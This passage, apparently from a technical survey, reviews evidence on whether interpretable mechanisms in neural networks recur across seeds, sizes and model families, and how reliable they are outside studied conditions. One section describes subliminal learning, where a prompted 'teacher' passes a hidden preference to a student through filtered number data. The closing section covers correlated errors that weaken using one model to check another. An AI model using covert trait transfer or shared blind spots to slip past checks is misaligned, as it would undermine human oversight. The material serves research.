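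These counts exaggerate the difference between the families, however. An ablation in Qwen2.5 removes a shared set of values, which disables the six or seven heads that read from it. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B can therefore affect up to 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The gap for facts is too large to explain this way, but the ablations that break factual recall may not be specific to it. In both of the larger Qwen models, the same shared values in the first layer were the most important ones for indirect objects and for facts. They may be part of some early processing that almost any task needs. Venkatesh's control ablations used other layers, so they do not rule this out.

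Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data and methods, so isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. Bhardia and colleagues could not find a small set of decisive heads in Llama3-8B or Gemma2-9B, which both use grouped-query attention, and this already counts against the broad version of the claim.

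A comparison of two code-writing models suggests that model families may be more alike in which concepts they represent than in how they represent them. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust. For a concept such as the "for" loop, 50 prompts used the loop and another 50 contained the word "for" only in places such as comments or variable names. Wilam calls the neurons that were active on every prompt in the first set the concept's circuit, which is a looser use of the term than usual because it leaves out the connections between neurons. A circuit's score is the share of its neurons that did not also respond to the bare word.

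The concept rankings from Qwen and DeepSeek were fairly similar, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the scores were highest in layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and in layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For six Python concepts that Wilam examined more closely, Qwen's circuits grew suddenly in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12.

The difference in location is hard to interpret, because if DeepSeek's circuits are nearly empty before layer 10, its high scores in layers 6 and 7 may rest on very few neurons. Wilam also used the same fixed threshold in both models to count a neuron as active, although activations can be larger in one model than in another. The finding on location conflicts with that of Wang and colleagues, in which matching features in Pythia and Mamba tend to be at similar relative depths. Wilam ablated the neurons to test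 whether they matter, but only in Qwen and only for Python. Of the seven concepts with results large enough to judge, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly and one failed.

### Circuits made of shared features

The most favourable result across different models comes from vision. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (ICML 2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues asked how much computation two large vision models share when both recognize the same thing, such as a rabbit. They built on *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025), which trains one dictionary of features on several models at once. Each entry then has a counterpart in every model, so there is no need to match separate dictionaries afterwards. The newer method extends this approach across layers to follow a computation through both models.

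For each class of image, the researchers pruned the dictionary down to the features that each model needed. After pruning, a typical pair of models shared a few hundred features. Those features alone gave 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features existed in both models, but only one model's circuit used them. The researchers also moved a class from one model to another without training the second model further, which is strong evidence that the shared features have similar functions in both.

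Training one dictionary on two models favours entries that suit both. The result therefore shows that common features are enough for most of the classification, but separate analyses of the two models might not have found the same ones. The percentages are also relative to the full circuits, which may be less accurate than the models. With a joint dictionary, an engineer could identify the same feature in different models almost automatically, because an entry keeps its number from one model to the next. However, someone would have to train a new dictionary for each new model.

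Apart from Trott's, hardly any of this evidence comes from several seeds of the same model. Most researchers compared single training runs of models that differed in size, data or design as well as seed. Most circuits therefore lack the measurements needed to put a statistical bound on how often they recur. The table shows how far each mechanism has recurred, and "untested" means none of the studies above made the comparison.

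| Mechanism | Across seeds | Across sizes | Across families | Across architectures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads | Untested | Yes, with two or more layers | Yes, including Pythia and Qwen2.5 | Mamba follows the same steps with different parts |
| Previous-token heads | Timing yes, layer less so | Timing yes, layer mostly no | Untested | Mamba uses a convolution instead |
| Indirect-object circuit | Untested | Timing and main steps yes, number of heads no | Similar types of head in GPT-2 and Pythia, but one has the opposite effect | Only an early look at Mamba |
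| Comparing numbers | Untested | Yes, in four Qwen models | Only the dependence on first digits | Untested |
| Factual recall | Untested | No, the key layer moved in Qwen2.5 | No, far more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia | Untested |
| Concepts in code | Untested | Untested | Ranking of concepts mostly yes, layers no | Untested |
| Recognizing a class of image | Untested | Untested | Mostly, in pairs of vision models with a joint dictionary | Untested |

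## Why mechanisms recur and whether recurrence can be controlled

Manufacturers make parts alike by controlling the materials and the process. Nobody exercises that control over induction heads, yet they form in model after model. Something must be making them alike, and anyone who expects to find them in a new network is assuming that the same cause will operate there.

### The proposed causes

Most of the candidate explanations for why mechanisms recur appear in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

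One cause of recurrence is that different training datasets share statistical regularities. Photographs and sentences record the same world, so things that occur together in one tend to occur together in the other. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they appear near one another in images, and found roughly the same arrangement of colours in models trained on text. A mechanism that recurs for this reason should keep recurring as long as new training data has the same regularities.

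The training objective may also matter. Each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet amounts to many tasks. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that the diversity of tasks is the key factor, provided that together they cover the structure of the data. A network with one narrow task might do better with a shortcut, as Huh and colleagues concede. Consistent with this, Mahner and colleagues found that 25 vision networks, each trained on a different task, shared unusually few dimensions with other models.

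Another explanation for recurrence is that training favours simple solutions. Many different computations can fit the same training data, and a network with billions of weights has room for very complicated ones. The bias towards simple ones arises partly because developers penalize large weights and partly because of how networks learn even without a penalty. If one solution is clearly the simplest, separate networks should all find it. This explanation is less useful when several solutions are equally simple, as with group operations, where the choice of circuits varies with the random seed.

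Mechanisms could recur more often in larger networks. A larger network can compute more functions, so the best solution is more likely to be among them, whereas two small networks may learn different approximations. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks also represented images more similarly to one another. But scale does not make every kind of component more common. Gurnee and colleagues found a smaller share of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small.

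Huh and colleagues also mention that developers often want human-like systems and prefer designs that suit the available hardware. Any recurrence that results from these preferences could end when they change.

Most large models share all of these causes, so comparing finished models can't show which one produced a particular mechanism. Identifying the cause requires experiments that change one at a time.

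### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after two years

Huh and colleagues support their hypothesis with a derivation for an idealized world. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each observation, such as a picture or a sentence, corresponds to exactly one event. A model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, its best solution is to give each observation x a vector f(x) such that

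f(x) · f(y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] + c

Here P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur close together, and c is a constant. The right-hand side depends only on how often the underlying events occur together. A model of pictures and a model of sentences will therefore give any two events the same similarity, apart from the constant.

The derivation requires a one-to-one match between observations and events, which real data lacks. For example, a caption omits most of what is in a picture, and no picture can convey the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that models trained on such data will converge only to the extent that their inputs share information.

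Huh and colleagues tested real models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model, then calculated the share that matched. Better language models had a higher share, but the highest was only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

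Several re-tests in 2026 narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways in which large models can look similar by chance. Some similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair, to see what scores chance would produce.

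The correction greatly weakened the trend for measures of overall arrangement. With one such measure, linear CKA, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

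*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) finds that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 images are the nearest 1%, and in such a small collection the nearest items may not be very similar. When the search covered 15 million images instead, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that handle the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models on the nearest 1% did hold up, so these models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

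Koepke and colleagues also found that similarity to vision models levelled off among recent language models, even as their scores on reasoning benchmarks rose. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, they found that the correlation between similarity and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. They found no significant correlation with performance on a mathematics benchmark. Even with good captions, the similarity score between vision and language models was only a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind of data.

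Caption noise can also change which models look most similar. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every 7-billion-parameter language model when each item had one caption. When the scores were corrected for noise, the encoder fell behind the Pythia models on one of the two datasets.

The evidence for a single representation across all kinds of data is therefore weak, but models trained on the same kind of data still agree when re-tested. However, the agreement scores compare how networks arrange their inputs, and different circuits could produce the same arrangement. The hypothesis is therefore a stronger reason to expect familiar features in a new network than to expect familiar circuits.

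### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take a more abstract approach and ask when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, or latent, which may be different for Alice and Bob. The theorem has three conditions:

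1. Agreement: both models assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
2. Mediation: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of the latent is known.
3. Redundancy: Alice can work out the value of her latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Given agreement and mediation, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Alice can work out the temperature from either of two well-separated regions of the gas, and once she knows it, the details of one region don't help her predict the other.

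Bob's latent explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain anything they have in common. If X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's latent, Bob's latent must therefore determine it too. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's latent can be a function of any latent he might choose only if X₁ and X₂ each reveal it.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The more common side is usually the same in both batches, and seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the more common side in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

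This is a good reason to expect some concepts to recur, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents. But many pairs of observables have no natural latent, and the predictions of real networks agree only roughly. The theorem also allows the function from Bob's latent to Alice's to be as complicated as a lookup table, so a network could contain all the information about a concept in a form that the rest of the network cannot easily use.

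### Spikes without function

This happens in the best controlled study of why a feature recurs, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It concerns how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. A language model starts by turning each token into a vector, called its embedding. Fu and colleagues measured how strongly the embeddings e(n) repeat at each frequency ν with a Fourier transform:

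F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

N is 1,000, and a period of T corresponds to the frequency 1/T. A spike at period 10 means the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

Every system tested had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, several language models with other architectures, and older methods that only give each word a vector. A count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

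A periodic pattern suggests that a model has learned something like the last digit of a number. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the remainder n mod T from the embedding. They scored it with

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

which is 0 for guessing and 1, or 100%, for a perfect probe. They trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of text, most with about 300 million parameters. At T = 10, the probe scored 85% on a transformer, which means it was right about 87% of the time. On an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, it did no better than chance, even though the LSTM had a larger spike at that period.

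Fu and colleagues prove that number embeddings can have a strong pattern at period T even when a linear probe can barely recover the numbers' remainders after division by T. Let Φ be the total strength of the pattern at period T and its harmonics. If the numbers are grouped by remainder, Φ/N equals the spread of the groups' average embeddings. If Φ is zero, the averages coincide and no linear probe can beat chance. But however large Φ is, there are embeddings for which the best linear probe is barely better than chance, because the embeddings within each group may be even more spread out than the averages.

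Their construction needs only one dimension:

e(n) = A(n mod T) + B⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. Take T = 10 and A = 5. If B = 0.03, the numbers ending in 0 lie between 0 and 3, those ending in 1 lie between 5 and 8, and so on, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly. If B = 31, the numbers ending in 0 lie at 0, 31, 62 and so on, with those ending in 1 at 5, 36 and 67. The ten groups are now mixed together along the whole line. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches and give each stretch one label, so it is right about 11% of the time. Φ is the same in both cases.

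With more dimensions, the probe can choose a direction v in which the groups are easy to tell apart. How well it can do so depends on the largest value of

vᵀS_B v / vᵀS_W v

where S_B describes the spread between the groups' averages and S_W the spread within groups. This value was about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM than for the transformer.

The LSTM presumably gives every number a different embedding, so a lookup table could still recover the last digit even though a linear readout can't. The theorem on natural latents might lead one to expect the embeddings to contain this information.

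### What has to be held constant

To find out which causes matter, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text. The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 appeared every time, but the probe's score varied:

| Change to the training text | κ at T = 10 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85% |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77% |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72% |
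| At most two numbers visible to one another | 53% |
| No number visible to any other | 45% |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 41% |
| Numbers exchanged with those of another text | 29% |
| Every number replaced by a random one | Chance |

In the last case, the researchers drew the replacements according to how often each number appeared in the original text, which kept the frequencies but removed any connection between a number and its surroundings. Frequencies alone are therefore enough to produce the spikes. To arrange numbers by their last digit, the transformer also had to learn from nearby words and other nearby numbers.

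The results also depended on the architecture and on the optimizer, which is the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. With the Muon optimizer, κ at T = 10 was 85% for the transformer, and 78% and 77% for two newer recurrent architectures, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. With the more common AdamW, the scores were 72%, 70% and 80%, so neither optimizer was better for all three. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, raised the LSTM from chance to 39%, so their absence explains some of the gap between the LSTM and the transformer.

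In another experiment, the researchers trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into blocks of three. To compute each block of the answer, the model had to add two blocks and a possible carry, then keep the remainder after dividing by 1,000. With either optimizer, the embeddings had the expected spikes and almost perfect probe scores at periods of 2, 5 and 10.

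When every number and every sum fitted in a single token, no sum wrapped round, so the task did not require remainders. The spikes then varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one of the two seeds produced a model that never learned to add new pairs of numbers. Models with the same data and architecture can therefore produce different results, though two seeds per setting are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

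The numeral system also mattered. When models were trained on addition in base 15, probes identified remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 perfectly. Models trained in base 16 had spikes at arbitrary frequencies, and probes performed at chance.

A Fourier spectrum is a quick way to recognize a familiar feature, but engineers cannot safely rely on it alone, because a Fourier spike appears even when the useful structure is missing. An infrared spectrum offers a similar check for a composite, but there a specification has fixed everything else that matters, and these features have no such specification. The probe is a better check, although it shows only that later layers could read the remainder, not that they do. There is some evidence that the structure is useful. When Fu and colleagues trained the models further on long addition, the one that had seen the original text learned markedly faster than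 the one that had seen random numbers.

These experiments also come closest to a production specification for a learned feature. They identify text, tokenizer, architecture and optimizer as things to hold constant, and give some idea of what happens when each changes. But they cover only one simple feature, and nobody has set tolerances for it, such as how much the training text can change before κ falls below a required level.

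### Copying a part instead of making it again

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by starting from an existing network. Many systems are fine-tuned versions of a base model, made by training its weights further on a smaller set of examples. Before fine-tuning starts, every copy has exactly the same mechanisms as the base model. Copying the finished part gives the developer more control than process control does, but only until fine-tuning begins. Tigges and colleagues saw attention heads change roles as a single model went on training, so fine-tuned versions may not keep every mechanism in its original place.

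Some evidence that descendants stay compatible comes from an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

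The effect seemed to depend on a shared starting point. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a teacher's preference passed to a student through numbers largely only when both had the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarizes their theoretical explanation. If both models start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's, even if the outputs are unrelated to that preference. Subliminal learning would then be a sign that two models still share internal structure.

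In later experiments, a shared base model helped but was not essential. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Qwen model wrote a million number sequences while prompted to love cats. After training, a student with the same base model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied the starting weights, data order, text, model size and architecture, and found that teacher and student did not need to share any of them.

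The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it in openly available models when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which learns a small adjustment to each weight matrix, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. A failure to transfer a preference is therefore poor evidence that two models have different mechanisms.

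*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tests compatibility more directly, using directions that produce a trait when added to a model's activations. Across ten traits, a direction most reliably helped a model predict text showing the trait when the text and the direction came from the same model. Directions transferred less well between unrelated models, but they worked in every setting between two members of the OLMo 3 family. This suggests that related models share some directions, but does not show that they share whole circuits.

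Models descended from the same base model inherit its weaknesses along with its useful mechanisms, so they may fail on the same inputs. The Ariane 5 accident illustrates this risk of copying.

### Training networks to have cleaner circuits

Developers can also change training to make mechanisms easier to identify. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each part had few connections. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text about equally well. Ablating only the parts in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

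*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers could also be explained individually, far more than in ordinary transformers.

Smaller circuits should be easier to identify and characterize. But limiting the number of connections does not standardize circuits, because it does not determine which circuit forms. Two sparse transformers could still do the same task in different ways, just as small networks do with group operations.

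Sparse training alone also doesn't help with the ordinary networks people already use. One possible link is a "bridge", a set of linear maps that converts activations between an existing transformer and a sparse one. Researchers train the bridge and the sparse transformer together so that a model combining layers from both networks can still predict text. If this worked well enough, engineers could study a mechanism in the sparse network and use the bridge to look for its counterpart in the ordinary one. They would still have to test whether the counterpart does the same job, because the ordinary network wasn't trained under the same sparsity constraint.

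## Whether a mechanism stays reliable outside the conditions in which it was studied

Finding a familiar mechanism in a new network helps an engineer only if someone has measured what that kind of mechanism does and under which conditions.

### What a data sheet would contain

A data sheet for a learned mechanism, like the one the FAA asks for with reusable software, would list the inputs it responds to, its effect on the network's output, how much both vary between instances, and its known failures. It should also give a reliable way to identify the mechanism, because a superficial sign, such as the Fourier spikes in some number embeddings, can appear without the useful structure. Two studies provide many of these entries.

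In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 on artificial curves, varying orientation and curvature together, and also tested changes such as colour. Each neuron responded to curves within its own range of orientations, across a wide range of radii and mostly regardless of colour and brightness. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so its response is fragile even for the inputs it detects best.

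For one neuron, a member of the team also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its activity, weighted by how often and how strongly it fired. The true share is probably higher, because many of the other images contained faint curves that the sorter had missed.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the copy suppression heads in GPT-2 small. When the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and makes the word less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the probability of a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

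To see how much of the head's behaviour this description covers, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected next, and only the part of its output that made those tokens less likely. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The share explained is

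1 − (change after removing everything else) / (change after removing the head's whole direct effect)

On text like GPT-2's training data, this came to 76.9% overall and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions the head affected most. The researchers could not say precisely when the head becomes active or how strongly.

The head improves the model's predictions over ordinary text but hurts performance on the indirect-object task, so anyone who had studied only that task would have listed it as harmful.

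The two percentages are not comparable because 55% is a share of what activates a neuron, while 76.9% is a share of a head's effect on the output. Both studies also provide little information about variation between instances. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, but had no mechanistic account of it in larger ones.

### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

The best evidence on operating range comes from much smaller networks. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to sort shuffled lists of 16 different whole numbers from smallest to largest. At each step, the network has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written. One attention layer is enough for this, so the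 second is spare.

The networks differed only in their starting weights, and all learned to sort lists of 16 items perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted every list, while the others got almost none right. Every network failed without the first attention layer. The researchers call networks that can do without the second layer "single-stage" and those that can't "two-stage". On lists longer than those in training, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, while the single-stage networks failed.

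The reason is that longer lists contain numbers that are closer together. If a list has K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

(N + 1) / (K + 1)

With N = 128, the average gap is 7.6 for 16 numbers and 2.0 for 64. For 128 numbers, every gap is exactly 1.

A single-stage network attends to the correct next number but also to several slightly larger ones, and its later layers probably select among these candidates. There are more candidates when the numbers are closer together. Single-stage networks gave substantial attention to about 3.6 positions at the training length and 8.7 at eight times that length. They also failed on shuffled runs of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56, which are no longer than the training lists. Close spacing therefore causes the failures, and length matters because numbers in longer lists are closer together.

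In two-stage networks, the first attention layer mostly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. At intermediate gaps, the first layer seems to set an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the second layer's search. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer usually attended to something between the current number and that one. At average gaps, the second layer's attention picked out the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first layer's.

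The researchers could control which mechanism formed by changing the size of the random starting weights. When these had a standard deviation of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 networks were two-stage. When the second layer's was raised to 0.013, all 100 were two-stage, and when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead, none were. A plausible explanation is that a layer with larger starting weights learns sooner. If the first layer learned to sort before the second became useful, little error would remain for the second to reduce. Task difficulty also mattered. Nearly all networks were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512.

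The pattern reversed when Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a related task, finding the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Some networks again used one attention layer and some used two, but now the single-stage networks did better on long lists. Two-stage networks did poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage networks handled those lists well but were worse with repeated numbers. Repeats may be hard because the attention given to each copy adds up. If the second-smallest number appears n times, the minimum needs an attention score more than ln n higher than each copy's to outweigh them all. In both tasks, a network did well on long lists if the inputs it handled poorly stayed rare.

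These results depend on the exact set-up. Single-stage networks with two attention heads per layer sorted longer lists without difficulty. Two-stage networks trained on lists of fewer than 16 numbers varied in how well they sorted longer ones, and none did so perfectly.

### What an engineer could conclude

Suppose an engineer needs one of the sorting networks to sort lists of 100 numbers but can test it only on lists of 16. The restriction is artificial here, but people often can't reproduce the conditions in which a real system will run. If the network sorts a million random lists of 16 without a mistake, the engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate on random lists of that length is below about 3 in a million. Both single-stage and two-stage networks would pass this test.

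More random tests would not help, because 16 random numbers from 1 to 128 form a consecutive run about once in 10¹⁸ lists. Training used only about 246 million lists.

The engineer could next remove the second attention layer and repeat the test. This quick check shows which mechanism the network has, but not which mechanism can handle 100 numbers. If the engineer assumed that simpler mechanisms are more reliable, they would wrongly choose a single-stage network for sorting. If they then preferred two-stage networks because of the sorting result, they would be wrong about finding the minimum. Identifying the mechanism helps predict performance on long lists only after someone has tested other networks with the same mechanism on such lists.

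Testing a sample of two-stage networks on long lists supports an inference about other networks trained the same way. If all 26 two-stage networks from the runs with equal starting weights sorted long lists, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of such networks that do so would be 89%. This bound would not cover networks whose second layer started with larger weights, because they come from a different training process. Gatmiry and colleagues found that some of those networks did worse on long lists, although they still counted as two-stage under the ablation test.

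Taking the mechanism apart was useful mainly because it showed why it fails, and so which condition to measure. An engineer who knows that spacing matters can test the mechanism on runs of 16 consecutive numbers, without using longer lists. The data sheet should therefore state the range of gaps as well as the range of lengths, just as the guidance unit on Ariane 5 needed a stated limit on horizontal velocity.

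### Whether a circuit holds for other forms of the same task

The range of conditions is harder to define for language models, because the same task can take many forms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar (active or passive), the complexity (two people or three) or the subject matter (names or single letters). For each of three models, they took the tasks that the model could do reasonably well and used an automated method to find a circuit for each variant, keeping the most important 5% of connections. They then tested whether the circuit found for one variant worked about as well on a second variant as the circuit found for the second variant itself.

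| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying the indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%). In one case, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit for recalling the first object in a list preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right answer when the question was about that object, but only 27% when it was about the eighth.

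The total mostly reflects one task, since the box task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Counting each direction separately also gives a better result, with 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeding. Even so, an engineer who assumed that a circuit would still work when the wording changed would often be wrong.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that differences between discovered circuits can be artefacts of the method used to find them. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, as if the models had specialized by token frequency.

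Further tests suggested that it had not. Connections that the method selected for only one group of tokens improved accuracy on other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction with new examples of the same kind also gave different connections. Makou and colleagues call the result "phantom specialization" and conclude that a model has several routes for the same computation, and that small differences between examples determine which ones the method keeps.

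Their tests can detect real specialization. The researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the text after one cue and answering from memory after another. In the six networks that demonstrably used different parts for the two rules, the same procedure found different circuits, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Makou and colleagues object to inferring different mechanisms from different connections alone, but they do not claim that all differences between circuits are phantom. They recommend testing each circuit under the other conditions. Rai and colleagues ran such tests and changed more about the inputs than how common the tokens were. Both teams found that circuits for copying a sequence carry over, which makes induction the best candidate for a circuit with a wide operating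 range.

The 86 pairs that worked in only one direction may not reflect separate mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer tokens achieved 92% accuracy on common ones, while circuits found with common tokens achieved only 72% on rarer ones, even though both appeared to use the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. Size can't explain the one-way results of Rai and colleagues, who kept it constant. However, they accounted for noise in the test examples but not for variation between repeated extractions of a circuit. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

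The circuit found for a task also depends on the discovery method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two methods to six tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

The level of detail also mattered. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, mostly the same parts recurred across examples. But with one method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of single neurons were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A coarse circuit may therefore hold across many conditions because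 its parts are ones the model uses for almost everything. A data sheet would have to name the discovery method and the level of detail, or a second team might not find the same part.

### Whether failures recur along with mechanisms

If separately trained networks share mechanisms, they may also share weaknesses, which matters when people use one model to check another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 language models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

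Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* suggests that this effect is strong.

In this 2026 benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

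Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same claims. Suppose the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept one false claim in a thousand, both accept about one in 3,800 when their errors have a correlation of 0.26, compared with one in a million when their errors are independent.

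In one test, the average correlation was 0.26 for models from different families, compared with 0.36 within a family. But mixing families helped little. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% in that test and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% in another, because the models' individual error rates also matter.

Gorbett and colleagues also used linear probes to read each model's judgement from its activations instead of its written answer. The probes' mistakes were about as correlated across models (0.28) as the mistakes in the written answers (0.25). This suggests that the shared errors are already present inside the models. But they had to train the probes on labelled claims, and similar training could itself explain the correlation.

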